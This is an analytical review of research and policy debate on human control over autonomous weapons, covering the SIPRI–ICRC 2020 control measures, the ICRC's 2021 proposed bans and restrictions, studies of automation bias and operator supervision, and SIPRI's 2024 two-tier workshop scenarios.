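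How closely people must control a weapon depends on the limits set for the attack, the surroundings and the way people work with the machine. Dahlmann and colleagues thought that the German air-defence gun MANTIS would be under sufficient control in many settings, even in a mode without human intervention. The panel cautioned that "boxed autonomy", its term for confining a weapon in time and space, can limit the damage a weapon does but does not make its behaviour inside the box more predictable.

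The panel accepted that several people could share authority, but it was stricter than Ekelhof because it wanted someone to follow the situation during the operation in case civilians arrived or a soldier surrendered. The F-16 strike she describes would meet this standard only if someone, perhaps at headquarters, had a current view of the compound and could call off the pilot.

### Three governments make a similar case

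In August 2018 the United Kingdom submitted to the expert group a working paper on human–machine "touchpoints", the points at which people control a weapon, from national policy and research through testing and training to the targeting cycle. Later that month a US paper on human–machine interaction argued that the aim should be for weapons to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Its approach relied on realistic testing, proper training and clear interfaces. In March 2019 Australia described its own "system of control", with layers of law, design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures, and an evaluation after use.

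The American argument moves furthest from the idea that human control means manual control. According to Dahlmann and colleagues, the United States is mainly concerned with controlling the effects of an attack. It holds that direct manual control can get in the way of a mission, while autonomous functions may help carry out a commander's intention on the battlefield. They contrast this with Germany, which tends to stress the dangers and wants closer regulation of how people reach decisions.

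The British and American papers came out after Lewis's report and Ekelhof's journal article, but the timing is weak evidence of influence. All three governments had run such targeting systems for years. The British shared the NATO doctrine that Roorda and Ekelhof had analysed, and the 2012 US directive already required testing, training and clear interfaces. The researchers and the governments were probably describing the same practice. The governments also had a political reason to describe it, since none of the three wanted a new treaty and a long list of existing controls makes one seem unnecessary.

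### UNIDIR's levels of decision and its exercises

After moving to UNIDIR, Ekelhof wrote *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (2020) with Giacomo Persi Paoli. UNIDIR presented it as an infographic for diplomats that sets out decisions at three levels. At the strategic level, political leaders decide whether to use force and for what purpose. At the operational level, commanders and their staffs plan the campaign and approve targets. At the tactical level, units carry out the attacks. The paper shows how decisions at one level affect the others and lists legal questions for each. According to Spazian and colleagues, it concludes that the human element is "distributed and context dependent".

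Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR put the idea to a wider group of 198 experts from 75 countries in a series of regional table-top exercises, which are structured discussions of imagined operations. The participants considered the technical, military and legal consequences of introducing autonomy at different steps of the targeting cycle. Many of their countries had no part in writing NATO's doctrine.

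The exercises produced a list of factors that should determine the type and level of control, including the weapon's technical characteristics, the rules and restrictions its users have developed for it, the target and its surroundings, the enemy, the military benefit of autonomy and the law. UNIDIR also concluded that a system performing every step of a mission by itself would in all likelihood be infeasible, unwanted by armed forces and unlawful. Limited autonomy in particular tasks and conditions could be feasible and lawful, as long as states applied the law strictly throughout the weapon's life cycle.

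An exercise like this can reveal where specialists from different countries agree. It cannot show how well people control a weapon in combat, because no participant operates one. Nor can it establish what governments think, with fewer than three participants per country on average. The technical part of the conclusion also dates from 2021, and AI has advanced a great deal since. More importantly, the conclusion is firmest about a machine that performs every step by itself. A Harpy performs only the last few that way, and whether that is acceptable depends on conditions that the exercises listed but did not rank or quantify.

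### Can planning replace judgement about a particular attack?

Supporters of distributed control have a strong practical argument. A rule about the operator regulates the wrong person and does not address most mistakes if people at headquarters choose the target, estimate the civilian harm and pick the weapon. Ekelhof warned that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly criticizes "phantom concerns" that come from misunderstanding technology and military operations. Additional Protocol I partly supports these writers because it places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

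The same article of the protocol also supports the critics, because it includes the duty to call off an attack if circumstances change. Planners cannot fulfil this duty in advance, since a plan contains only what they knew when they made it. Sharkey's standards address such changes directly. ICRAC welcomed the panel's distinction on the understanding that responsibility ultimately lies in the specific context in which someone uses force. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered the Dutch idea of a "wider loop" of control "deeply problematic" where it leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially among civilians.

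Critics also worry about responsibility. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, from the European Society of International Law, reports that some delegations asked whether counting everyone involved would dilute responsibility. Egypt asked whether the expert group should begin with the operators. If control is a total to which everyone contributes, rather than a standard that each person must meet, careful engineers might make up for a careless commander. Ekelhof herself accepted that accountability could suffer if armed forces introduced new technology without thinking through its effect on the process.

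The F-16 and Harpy examples show where the two sides disagree. The F-16 pilot makes no judgement about the compound, but others have studied it, its surroundings and the harm that bombing it would cause. Staff launching a Harpy cannot do the same for a radar they have not located. The F-16 example shows that the person who releases the weapon need not be the one who judges the target, but not that an attack is under control when nobody has judged that particular target.

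Supporters can reply that planners may know enough about an area to be confident about anything the weapon might find there. This is convincing for a small stretch of open sea over a short period, but much less so for a city. Sari (2026) notes that armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly in places with few civilians, against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft. He expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and surroundings, where approval in advance would be harder to justify.

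A long process can also be unreliable. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* discusses the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, an attack on a fixed target chosen in advance. Intelligence staff had mistaken the embassy's location for that of a Yugoslav military supply office, and later reviews did not catch the error. The aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs, as in Ekelhof's example, and killed three people. A more thoughtful crew would probably not have helped, since the crew had the same wrong information. Several layers of review add much less protection than they seem to if they all depend on the same mistaken fact.

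The panel's position that control is needed both before and during use fits these cases best. It does not specify what someone must know about each attack or how recently they must have checked that information. Ekelhof, Lewis and Dahlmann took part in a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm that contributed to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). That report, which SIPRI wrote with the ICRC, addressed who must exercise control, over what, when and how.

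## The SIPRI–ICRC report of 2020 and its three kinds of control

An autonomous weapon strikes when something in its surroundings triggers it, such as a radar signal or a heat pattern that matches its stored description of a target. In a press release of 2 June 2020, SIPRI (2020) quoted Vincent Boulanin, one of the report's four authors, on the main concern, that "the user does not know or choose the specific target". The user also does not know exactly when or where the weapon will apply force. SIPRI and the ICRC treated this uncertainty as the core problem, and nearly all the controls they proposed are ways to reduce or compensate for it.

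### A workshop with invented attacks

The report grew out of a workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019. Participants worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, in the air, on the surface of the sea and under water. The organisers varied whether civilians or surrendering soldiers were present and how broadly the weapon's targets were described. They also varied the weapon's sensors, radio link, destructive effects, loitering time and reliance on machine learning.

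SIPRI and the ICRC concluded from the exercise that no single combination of controls is likely to suit every situation. The exercise was a structured discussion, not a test with weapons or operators. The published text lists what the organisers varied but leaves out the individual scenarios and the points on which participants disagreed, so readers cannot trace how the exercise led to the conclusions. The conclusions are those of the four authors, and the participants did not have to endorse them.

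### Legal, ethical and military reasons for control

The legal case for human control starts from the judgment that IHL requires. Nobody can express expected civilian deaths and military advantage in the same unit, so a person has to weigh one against the other. The answer also depends on the circumstances. A house that enemy troops are using may be a lawful target, but not once they stop using it, and by then a weapon may already be searching for it. Attackers must also be able to limit the effects of their weapons, so they need to be able to roughly foresee them.

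Participants at the ICRC's 2016 meeting had been unable to settle when an attack legally begins. SIPRI and the ICRC held that it begins when someone activates the weapon. From that moment the weapon directly endangers anyone in its area who fits its target description, even if its sensors have not found them yet. On this reading, a Harpy crew must judge at launch whether the whole search is lawful. The attack, and the duty to call it off if circumstances change, then last as long as the search.

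Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether technology could solve these legal problems. Some thought engineers might one day build weapons so capable that users would need little control during an attack. Others held that the law requires a person's judgment however capable the weapon is. Both groups accepted that users should at least control the weapon's settings, its surroundings and the way people interact with it, and the report's three kinds of control come from this agreement.

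The ethical reasons for human control mostly follow the ICRC's 2018 paper on intent and moral responsibility. People who judge a weapon by its results can disagree about which results matter most. A commander may feel obliged to use an autonomous weapon because it keeps soldiers out of danger, while people who live nearby care most about their own safety. People who judge a weapon by how the decision to use force is made ask for more. The strict form of their view requires someone to reason about every use of force, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons that endanger people. Programming a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag would not satisfy them, because the user still could not show mercy for a reason no programmer had foreseen.

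Armed forces have their own reasons for wanting control, since they don't want a weapon to hit their own troops or work against the wider plan. SIPRI and the ICRC based this argument partly on the weakness of the technology, and some of that evidence is now out of date. They illustrated the limits of computer vision with a 2012 blog post about a photograph of President Obama playing a prank while onlookers laugh. Software at that time could detect the smiles but not identify the joke, whereas today's AI models can explain such a picture. They also argued that a weapon will meet situations its user did not foresee, and that an enemy will try to create them, and this part of the argument still holds.

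### Who must control what, and when

In 2014, UNIDIR left open what "meaningful human control" should be control over. SIPRI and the ICRC specified the use of the weapon in a specific attack and the consequences of that attack. For legal purposes, those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack must exercise this control.

SIPRI and the ICRC disagreed with a tendency they had noticed among delegations in Geneva to treat every phase of a weapon's life cycle as equally important. The expert group's 2018 report had divided that cycle into phases, from early study to assessment after use. SIPRI and the ICRC worked backwards from the attack, asking what a user must be able to do during it and then requiring designers, testers and trainers to make that possible. If an operator has to be able to stop the weapon, for example, engineers must provide a suitable interface, and trials with real users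 must show whether they can work with it in time.

SIPRI and the ICRC gave planning a smaller role than Ekelhof's "distributed control" does. They agreed that many people in the targeting cycle share control and that safeguards should exist at several points. But they held that work at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, because only the people using the weapon can judge the particular attack. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, repeated this point for military readers in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. She added that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems so that they operate at human speed, because a faster machine can leave people no time to intervene.

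Overall, the report requires users to have *reasonable certainty* about the weapon's effects where they use it, so they must understand both the weapon and the surroundings. They must also exercise *judgement and intent* in each attack, which means having effective influence over how the weapon functions in that attack.

A user can meet one part without the other. A crew that sends a weapon into an empty stretch of sea may be quite certain that it will hit only warships, yet make no decision about any particular ship. An operator who approves each target on a screen makes such decisions but may have little idea of who is just outside the picture. The second part is harder to apply because SIPRI and the ICRC did not specify how much influence is "effective", so a government could argue that setting an area and a time limit before launch is enough.

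### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

In its press release, SIPRI called the report the first of its kind to outline specific control measures. Many of the measures were not new, since UNIDIR had discussed limits on area, time and target type six years earlier. The report was new in grouping measures by what they control, and in treating a weakness in one kind of control as a reason to tighten the others.

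**Controls on the weapon's parameters of use** are limits that people build into the weapon or set before an attack. They include:

- *Target type and profile.* The profile is the description that the weapon compares with its sensor data, such as heat, weight, speed, radio emissions or shape. A narrow profile for a type of tank is safer than a broad one for large vehicles. Users can also add a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as hospitals and schools.
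- *Area and duration.* Users may fix the weapon in one place, confine it to a zone or switch it off after a set time. The longer it searches and the farther it moves, the more the situation can change.
- *Effects.* Users need to know what kind of munitions the weapon can deliver and how many, so that they can estimate the harm to anyone nearby.
- *Fail-safes.* The weapon stops, returns or destroys itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area or time.

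A target profile describes physical features, but legal protection depends on what people and objects are doing. A lorry that carried shells in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon and look the same. SIPRI and the ICRC therefore doubted that parameters alone would be enough in most combat.

**Controls on the environment** keep the weapon and civilians apart. Armed forces can limit the weapon to places where no civilians are present, or keep civilians out while it operates. They can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea and in the air, and put up barriers and warning signs on land.

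Armies have used these controls before, fencing and marking minefields, but mines still harmed so many civilians that states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Civilians keep their legal protection even if they ignore a warning or never see it. SIPRI and the ICRC insisted that users must still judge each attack after clearing an area.

**Controls through human–machine interaction** let people supervise the weapon and intervene. An operator might authorise or veto a strike, abort the mission, switch the weapon off or take over by remote control. How well this works depends on the equipment. Live video shows more of a target's surroundings than a symbol on a radar screen does. The delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a veto that takes a minute to arrive is too late to stop a weapon that dives at its target within seconds.

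SIPRI and the ICRC write that armed forces already combine these controls in existing weapons. Their claim that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision goes too far, because in the same passage they treat landmines as a crude autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise.

### Choosing, approving and rubber-stamping

Supervision can mean very different amounts of human involvement. SIPRI and the ICRC distinguished these by adapting a classification by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, which is similar to the levels he and Tamburrini proposed for ICRAC.

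| Type | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack they order | Deliberate about the target before every use of force |
| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Choose from the list |
| 3 | Selects one target | Approve the strike |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | May veto or cancel |

Type 1 is a remote-controlled weapon, and Type 4 is an autonomous one. Types 2 and 3 count as remote-controlled only if the operator really deliberates. If the operator rubber-stamps the machine's choice, SIPRI and the ICRC regarded the weapon as an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

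This is a sensible answer to the problem of Asaro's button-pusher, but it makes the category hard to verify. The same Type 3 weapon could be remote-controlled in an army that gives its operators two minutes and a clear picture, and effectively autonomous in one that gives them five seconds. To tell which, an inspector would have to study training, workload and records of past decisions. SIPRI and the ICRC set no minimum time and offered no other test for telling approval from rubber-stamping.

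SIPRI and the ICRC gave specific reasons why people supervise machines poorly. One is *automation bias*, the excessive trust in machines that UNIDIR had warned about in 2016. Operators pay less attention to a system the more reliable they think it is, especially if they have several machines to watch. The opposite error is *under-trust*, when operators ignore correct information or override the machine without good reason. It often follows false alarms or a confusing display. SIPRI and the ICRC gave the *Vincennes* shootdown as an example.

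Another difficulty is the *out-of-the-loop problem*, which UNIDIR had also described, in which a person must suddenly take over from an automated system. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 faced this when their autopilot handed them control before the 2009 crash. SIPRI and the ICRC also blamed it for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The US Army researcher John Hawley reported that the Patriot commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

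Training can help if it teaches operators when to distrust the system and how to handle unusual cases, and if they keep practising. A display that shows how reliable its information is can also help. But people concentrate better when searching for something than when only watching, so SIPRI and the ICRC inferred that direct remote control of targeting might be preferable wherever there is time for it. This comes close to an argument against autonomous weapons outside missile defence, although their recommendations do not go that far.

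In 2020 there was little experimental evidence on how soldiers respond to advice from AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Horowitz also co-wrote the 2015 CNAS primer. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier nine-country survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

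In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for the cadets' better scores in practice rounds. They also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concluded that distrust was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably far too high because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

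*Black Box Warfare*, a larger experiment, had 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, they also tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked a lot of civilian harm. Adding explanations reduced the distrust and made them consider the recommendations more carefully.

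Both experiments count against the idea that military personnel automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. No participant was under fire or had to watch a weapon for hours, so the results are better evidence about Types 2 and 3 than about the veto in Type 4. Keeping a bored supervisor alert remains just as serious a problem. In later work on systems that only advise people, SIPRI (2025) still warned that automation bias could turn the human into a "passive approver".

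### How many people one weapon needs

One person can hardly watch the target, the surroundings and the machine at once. SIPRI and the ICRC recommended giving these tasks to several people with clearly defined roles, and quoted a staffing formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study rescue robots:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

The number of people needed (Nh) is the number of vehicles (Nv), plus the number of payloads on them, such as cameras or weapons (Np), plus one safety officer. Two vehicles with one payload each need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 people. Errors may go unnoticed if the team is smaller, while a team that is too large coordinates less well and exposes more people to danger unnecessarily.

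The formula came from work on search and rescue, in which people direct robots from a distance. *Teams*, a survey of research on human–robot interaction, reports that field trials strongly support Murphy's view that a rescue robot needs at least two operators. It also cites researchers in other fields who think that one person can manage several robots if they are autonomous enough.

For 100 vehicles with one payload each, the formula gives 201 people. But Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes exercises in the US military's OFFSET programme in which a single "swarm commander" directed more than 100 ground and air robots by choosing from prepared manoeuvres. In one analysis, the commander's estimated workload was normal 95 per cent of the time, and the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

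Those robots collected information and did not choose targets to attack. Three and a half minutes of overload may be tolerable during a building survey, but a loitering weapon could find and destroy a vehicle in that time.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, explain that there is no universal limit on how many robots one person can handle, because the number depends on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour. It may also depend on whether the swarm has just changed size. In the second of their two small studies, 18 people watched short clips of simulated drones and had to report the colour of one that disappeared. They were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight drones than when its size had stayed the same.

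A headcount also leaves out skill, time and the danger to civilians. Murphy and Burke's formula requires the same number of people for two slow robots in a collapsed building as for two armed drones over a city, and five badly trained people would satisfy it. Dividing the tasks among several people is good advice even without the formula.

### One weapon in two places

How strict each control must be depends on the weapon, the place and the people. The relevant traits of the weapon are its type of target, effects, mobility, sensors, complexity and duration of operation. Users must also consider how predictable the place is, how well they can observe it, whether they can control who enters, and how the enemy could interfere. The people's physical and mental capacity, their understanding of the system and how well they divide the work matter too.

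The type of target matters most. A soldier can surrender or be wounded, and a civilian may join the fighting or leave it. SIPRI and the ICRC therefore thought that weapons aimed at people would probably need human supervision or direct control in all circumstances. Weapons aimed at objects might not need supervision in a few narrow cases where the other two kinds of control give enough certainty.

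Suppose an army has a loitering munition that recognises military vehicles by their shape. The army first uses it against a column crossing an empty desert, and later wants to use it against vehicles on the edge of a town, where the enemy is jamming radio signals.

| Control | Empty desert, working link | Edge of a town, jammed link |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Armoured vehicles | Must narrow to a tank type that only the enemy uses |
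| Area and duration | A wide zone for 30 minutes | Must shrink to one stretch of road for a few minutes |
| Effects | Standard warhead | Must be small enough to spare nearby houses |
| Fail-safe | Destroys itself at the boundary or time limit | Must fly clear of the town before it switches off or destroys itself |
| Environment | Recent surveillance has found no civilians | Fails, because the army cannot keep residents away |
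| Supervision | Operator watches live video and can veto | Fails, because neither video nor orders get through |

In the desert, the three kinds of control support one another. If a family drives into the zone, the target profile should exclude their car, and the operator can also see it and veto a strike. The commander can be fairly sure of the weapon's effects for half an hour.

Near the town, two of the three kinds of control are lost, and the army has to rely on the weapon's parameters. SIPRI and the ICRC advised users to plan for jamming before launch and to compensate with tighter limits on targets and with fail-safes. But the controls can make up for one another only to a limited extent. Even with the narrowest target profile, the commander would not know that a bus had stopped beside the tank or that the tank's crew had climbed out to surrender. The commander would no longer be reasonably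 certain of the weapon's effects and would be wrong to launch it in autonomous mode.

The fail-safe also creates a military problem. The safest setting would end the mission as soon as the radio link fails, but an enemy could then defeat every munition with a jammer. Commanders therefore have a strong incentive to let the weapon continue after the link fails, even though nobody can supervise it then.

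### Five recommendations and two gaps

SIPRI and the ICRC addressed five recommendations to states:

1. Concentrate on how human control measures should work in practice.
2. Use the three kinds of control to develop any internationally agreed limits, whether these are binding rules, standards or best practice.
3. Clarify where IHL already limits autonomous weapons and where new rules or guidance may be necessary.
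4. Build new rules on existing law and military practice, and make them about what people must do.
5. Consider human control in the early study, development and purchase of weapons, including in testing and legal reviews.

In the fourth recommendation, SIPRI and the ICRC warned against writing detailed technical criteria for human control, which they thought would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive. Rules about a particular sensor or algorithm could soon be out of date, whereas a duty to supervise a weapon would still apply if the technology changed. They expected states to do better with limits on certain types of weapon and on the circumstances of use, and with requirements for supervision and intervention. Such rules last longer but are harder to verify. An inspector can test whether a self-destruct timer works, but cannot easily establish whether a commander understood what was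 in the target area.

The report's first gap is its lack of thresholds. SIPRI and the ICRC gave no maximum search time or area, no acceptable error rate and no measure of "reasonable certainty", so two governments could check the Harpy against the whole list of controls and still reach opposite conclusions.

The lack of numerical limits is defensible, because thirty minutes may be short over the open ocean and far too long over a market, so any single number would be wrong most of the time. The CCW's mine protocol does contain numerical limits, but they apply to particular kinds of mine, not to a category that ranges from naval guns to loitering munitions. Even so, the report could have worked out limits for a few common weapons, starting with the Stockholm scenarios.

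The second gap is legal. SIPRI and the ICRC acknowledged that experts disagree about how many of the control measures IHL already requires, and left the question for states to discuss. The answer matters a great deal in Geneva because a government can say that it needs only better compliance, not a new treaty, if existing law already requires all the measures. But if the law requires only some of them, a state can omit the others without breaking any rule until it accepts a new one.

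The two groups of experts at the workshop agreed on the controls, but they disagree about how long human supervision will be needed. Those who trust in technology accept the controls as a remedy for machines that are not good enough yet, so they could drop supervision once the software improves. The others consider the duty to judge each attack permanent. AI has improved greatly since 2020, which makes the disagreement more pressing. SIPRI took up the legal question in a follow-up study and briefed the expert group's delegates on it in June 2021.

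## Studies since 2021 that turned control measures into proposed rules

In 2020, SIPRI and the ICRC left states to decide whether the control measures they had described should become law. Eleven months later, on 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) asked states to adopt new legally binding rules that would ban two groups of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It had called for international limits since 2015, but had left open whether these should be a treaty, policy standards or shared practices.

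### Two bans and four kinds of restriction

The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If users cannot tell what will trigger a strike, they cannot limit the harm, and nobody can establish afterwards why the weapon hit a particular person or object. The ICRC considered such weapons already unlawful because they are indiscriminate, but wanted a treaty to make clear which weapons these are. It was especially worried about software that is opaque or changes its targeting criteria during use.

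The second ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC doubted that any target profile could describe who is a lawful target, since people surrender and join or leave the fighting in too many different ways. It also objected on ethical grounds to "death by algorithm". It cited as a precedent the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which are also triggered by people. The ICRC still knew of no other autonomous weapon in use against people, so the ban would have removed little from existing arsenals.

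This ban would not protect the crew of a tank, because the weapon's target is the tank. The ICRC wrote that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but are most acute where people are the target. The distinction makes legal sense, since a tank remains a lawful target much more reliably than a person does. It is harder to defend ethically, because the same process of sensors and software would kill the crew.

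For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed restrictions on targets, scope of use, situations of use and human–machine interaction. These restrictions closely follow the 2020 measures, with some changes.

| Measure in 2020 | ICRC proposal in 2021 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | Limits on target types, such as only objects that are military by nature | Adds a legal category |
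| Area and duration | Limits on both | Limits must allow human judgment about a specific attack |
| Effects, including the number of munitions | Limits on the scale of use | Covers the number of strikes, but does not mention the warhead |
| Fail-safes | No separate item | Dropped from the list |
| Keeping civilians and weapon apart | Limits on situations of use, such as only where no civilians are present | Becomes a possible condition for any use |
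| Supervision and the ability to intervene | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Becomes a requirement |
| Supervision or direct control of weapons aimed at people | Ban on these weapons | Replaces control with prohibition |
| Reasonable certainty about effects | Ban on unpredictable weapons | Turns a standard for users into a test for weapons as well |

The phrase "military by nature" covers objects such as missiles, warships and military radars, but not a pick-up truck that fighters are using. The Harpy would meet this limit on targets. It would have more trouble meeting the other limits, since it searches a wide area and its crew cannot step in after launch.

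The ICRC based the four restrictions on what armed forces already did with most autonomous weapons, which made them easier to defend as realistic. But they are not yet worded precisely enough for a treaty. Two of them use "such as" to introduce examples, so a government could accept a limit on situations of use and still send weapons into places where civilians live. The ICRC expected more discussion of what the bans and restrictions would cover.

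Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that machines could obey the law better than people do. The ICRC replied that people use the weapons in either case, and that the proper comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not. This comparison works well when the two weapons have the same sensors and warhead. But a commander's real alternative may be unguided artillery, and then the autonomous weapon could be the more precise of the two.

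### What existing law already asks of users

A month later SIPRI published its study of the legal question that the 2020 report had left open. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, drew on legal research and a series of online discussions with experts. They concluded that armed forces can respect IHL only if they meet three conditions:

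- They can *foresee* whether a weapon's effects would break the law.
- They can *administer* the weapon during its operation, so that they can limit its effects as the law requires.
- They can *trace* what the weapon did back to the people responsible.

The third condition goes beyond the measures of 2020, which apply before or during an attack. It matters because the law on war crimes is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. If a commander gives a loitering munition too large a search area and it destroys a bus, the commander almost certainly did not intend to kill civilians, and the likelier fault is a failure to take precautions. Additional Protocol I does not clearly make that failure a war crime, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness counts as acting "wilfully". Prosecuting the programmer would be harder still, since they may have finished work years before the war began. Boulanin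 and colleagues suggested that armed forces record each decision and fit weapons with recorders for sensor data and communications.

Boulanin and colleagues also found that IHL does not specify in general how much people must be involved. It can be read as regulating only effects, which would let a military use any mix of people and machines that produces lawful results, or as also requiring people to make certain judgments themselves. They did not choose between these readings, but gave delegates a list of questions about who must do what, when and where. The list is useful for preparing a national position, but it cannot settle a dispute between two governments that answer the questions differently.

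SIPRI then published a report on accountability in October 2022 and a report on what IHL permits, prohibits and requires, by Bruun, Bo and Goussac, in March 2023.

### Why a means of intervening can fail

The ICRC's list requires timely intervention, which depends on the equipment that connects the operator to the weapon. In July 2022, UNIDIR published a study of that equipment, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), which reviewed research on automation and drew on interviews with eight specialists. An interface, such as a control panel or touchscreen, has to let operators observe what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it.

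Operators also need what engineers call situation awareness, which has three levels. An air-defence commander first perceives that several aircraft have entered the area, then understands how they affect the mission, then predicts where they are likely to attack. A good display can help with all three, but an operator whose screen shows every aircraft correctly may still be unable to judge which one matters.

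Puscas gave several reasons why an operator with a working stop control may not use it in time. Operators' attention can lapse, as earlier studies had described. They also lose skills as a system becomes more reliable, so they cope badly on the rare occasions when it fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the tallest trees fall the farthest.

Operators may also misjudge how much the machine is doing. Studies of partly automated cars found a dangerous zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they think the car is handling more than it is. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a confusing display, too little training and ten seconds to veto the computer's choice. Hawley, the US Army researcher, concluded from experience with such systems that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

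Simplifying the screen does not necessarily help, since many specialists think a simple display only hides the system's complexity from the person who has to manage it. Software that learns during use adds another problem, because operators train on one version and then supervise another. Designers can have the software display explanations of its actions, but an explanation of what it has just done is of little use in the seconds before a strike, and live explanations give a busy operator more to read.

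Remedies include prompts that remind operators to check the system, but Puscas thought it more important to give operators meaningful tasks throughout, supported by long and repeated training. Most of her evidence comes from aviation, cars and older automated weapons, because few studies of newer systems existed. It still shows that a treaty requiring only "the ability to intervene" would permit weapons that nobody could stop in practice. A useful rule would also have to cover training, workload and the time available.

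### Testing a two-tier approach on invented weapons

By 2023 several groups of states had submitted their own drafts in Geneva. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed draft articles based on existing IHL, while Argentina, the Philippines and 12 other states proposed a draft protocol. UNIDIR compared the proposals in a resource paper for delegates. Many of the proposals followed what diplomats call the "two-tier approach", which bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest, as does the ICRC's position.

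There was agreement on a two-tiered structure but not on what each tier should contain. In *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, SIPRI researcher Bruun (2024) found at least four ways of dividing the tiers. One proposal would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, which would bring back the old dispute about definitions. Bruun put whatever would be unlawful in all circumstances in the first tier, and limits and requirements for everything else in the second.

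SIPRI brought 22 experts to Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024 to find out what each tier might contain. The group included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents. They assessed two imaginary loitering munitions, first as if reviewing a new weapon and then for a particular mission. For the missions, they filled in a form listing possible control measures under the three headings of the 2020 report.

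The first munition, Alpha-100, could spend up to two hours searching 20 square kilometres for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its software followed fixed rules and recognised targets with 85 per cent accuracy in clear conditions and 65 per cent in cluttered surroundings. The second, Beta-100, looked for armed people in uniform for up to 20 minutes. Both were meant mainly for places where jamming would prevent anyone from calling them back.

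| Scenario | Experts' view |
|---|---|
| Tanks in an area without civilians | Most tolerated it |
| Tanks, with software built by machine learning | About half rejected the software, although accuracy rose to 95 per cent |
| Pick-up trucks with mounted guns, civilians possibly nearby | More than half rejected such targets altogether |
| Soldiers in trenches | Evenly divided |
| Civilians taking part in the fighting, recognised by weapon and posture | All rejected it |

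The dispute over the trenches was about when a commander has to know that a soldier is not surrendering. One side thought the risk of killing wounded or surrendering soldiers was too high even where there were no civilians. The other side replied that users make this judgment when they activate the weapon and that existing practice allows some delay before the strike, but accepted that the delay would have to be short and the area small.

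An accuracy figure of 85 per cent means little by itself, though many experts thought it too low for any use. Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and the software classifies 85 per cent of each correctly. It will find 17 of the tanks and mistake 30 civilian vehicles for tanks. At 95 per cent, it will find 19 tanks and still mistake 10 civilian vehicles for tanks. If no civilian vehicles were present, the same software would make no such mistakes. The experts recognised part of this problem, since they wanted users to know how well a weapon distinguishes true targets from false ones.

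The experts also disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons wherever civilians may be present. The United States had argued in March 2023 that such a ban could lead to more deaths, because an accurate autonomous weapon with a small warhead might defend a town more safely than the alternatives. Many experts would accept use among civilians only if an operator watched in real time and could intervene. Others thought tighter limits on time and area could be enough, or that a very valuable target could justify more risk.

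Bruun's most useful finding is that the experts were less worried by one source of uncertainty than by several together. The target might change its status, civilians might enter the area, or the software might behave unexpectedly. When more than one of these applied, most experts considered the attack problematic or impermissible. Negotiators could turn this into a rule, using the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons as a model. That protocol forbids dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on military targets within a concentration of civilians, without banning all use of the weapons or all attacks in such places.

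A rule on combinations of uncertainties would have gaps. A Harpy attacks a reliable type of target using a simple signal match, so only its surroundings are uncertain, and it might satisfy the rule even when used over a town. States would therefore need a separate limit for cases where one uncertainty is serious enough on its own.

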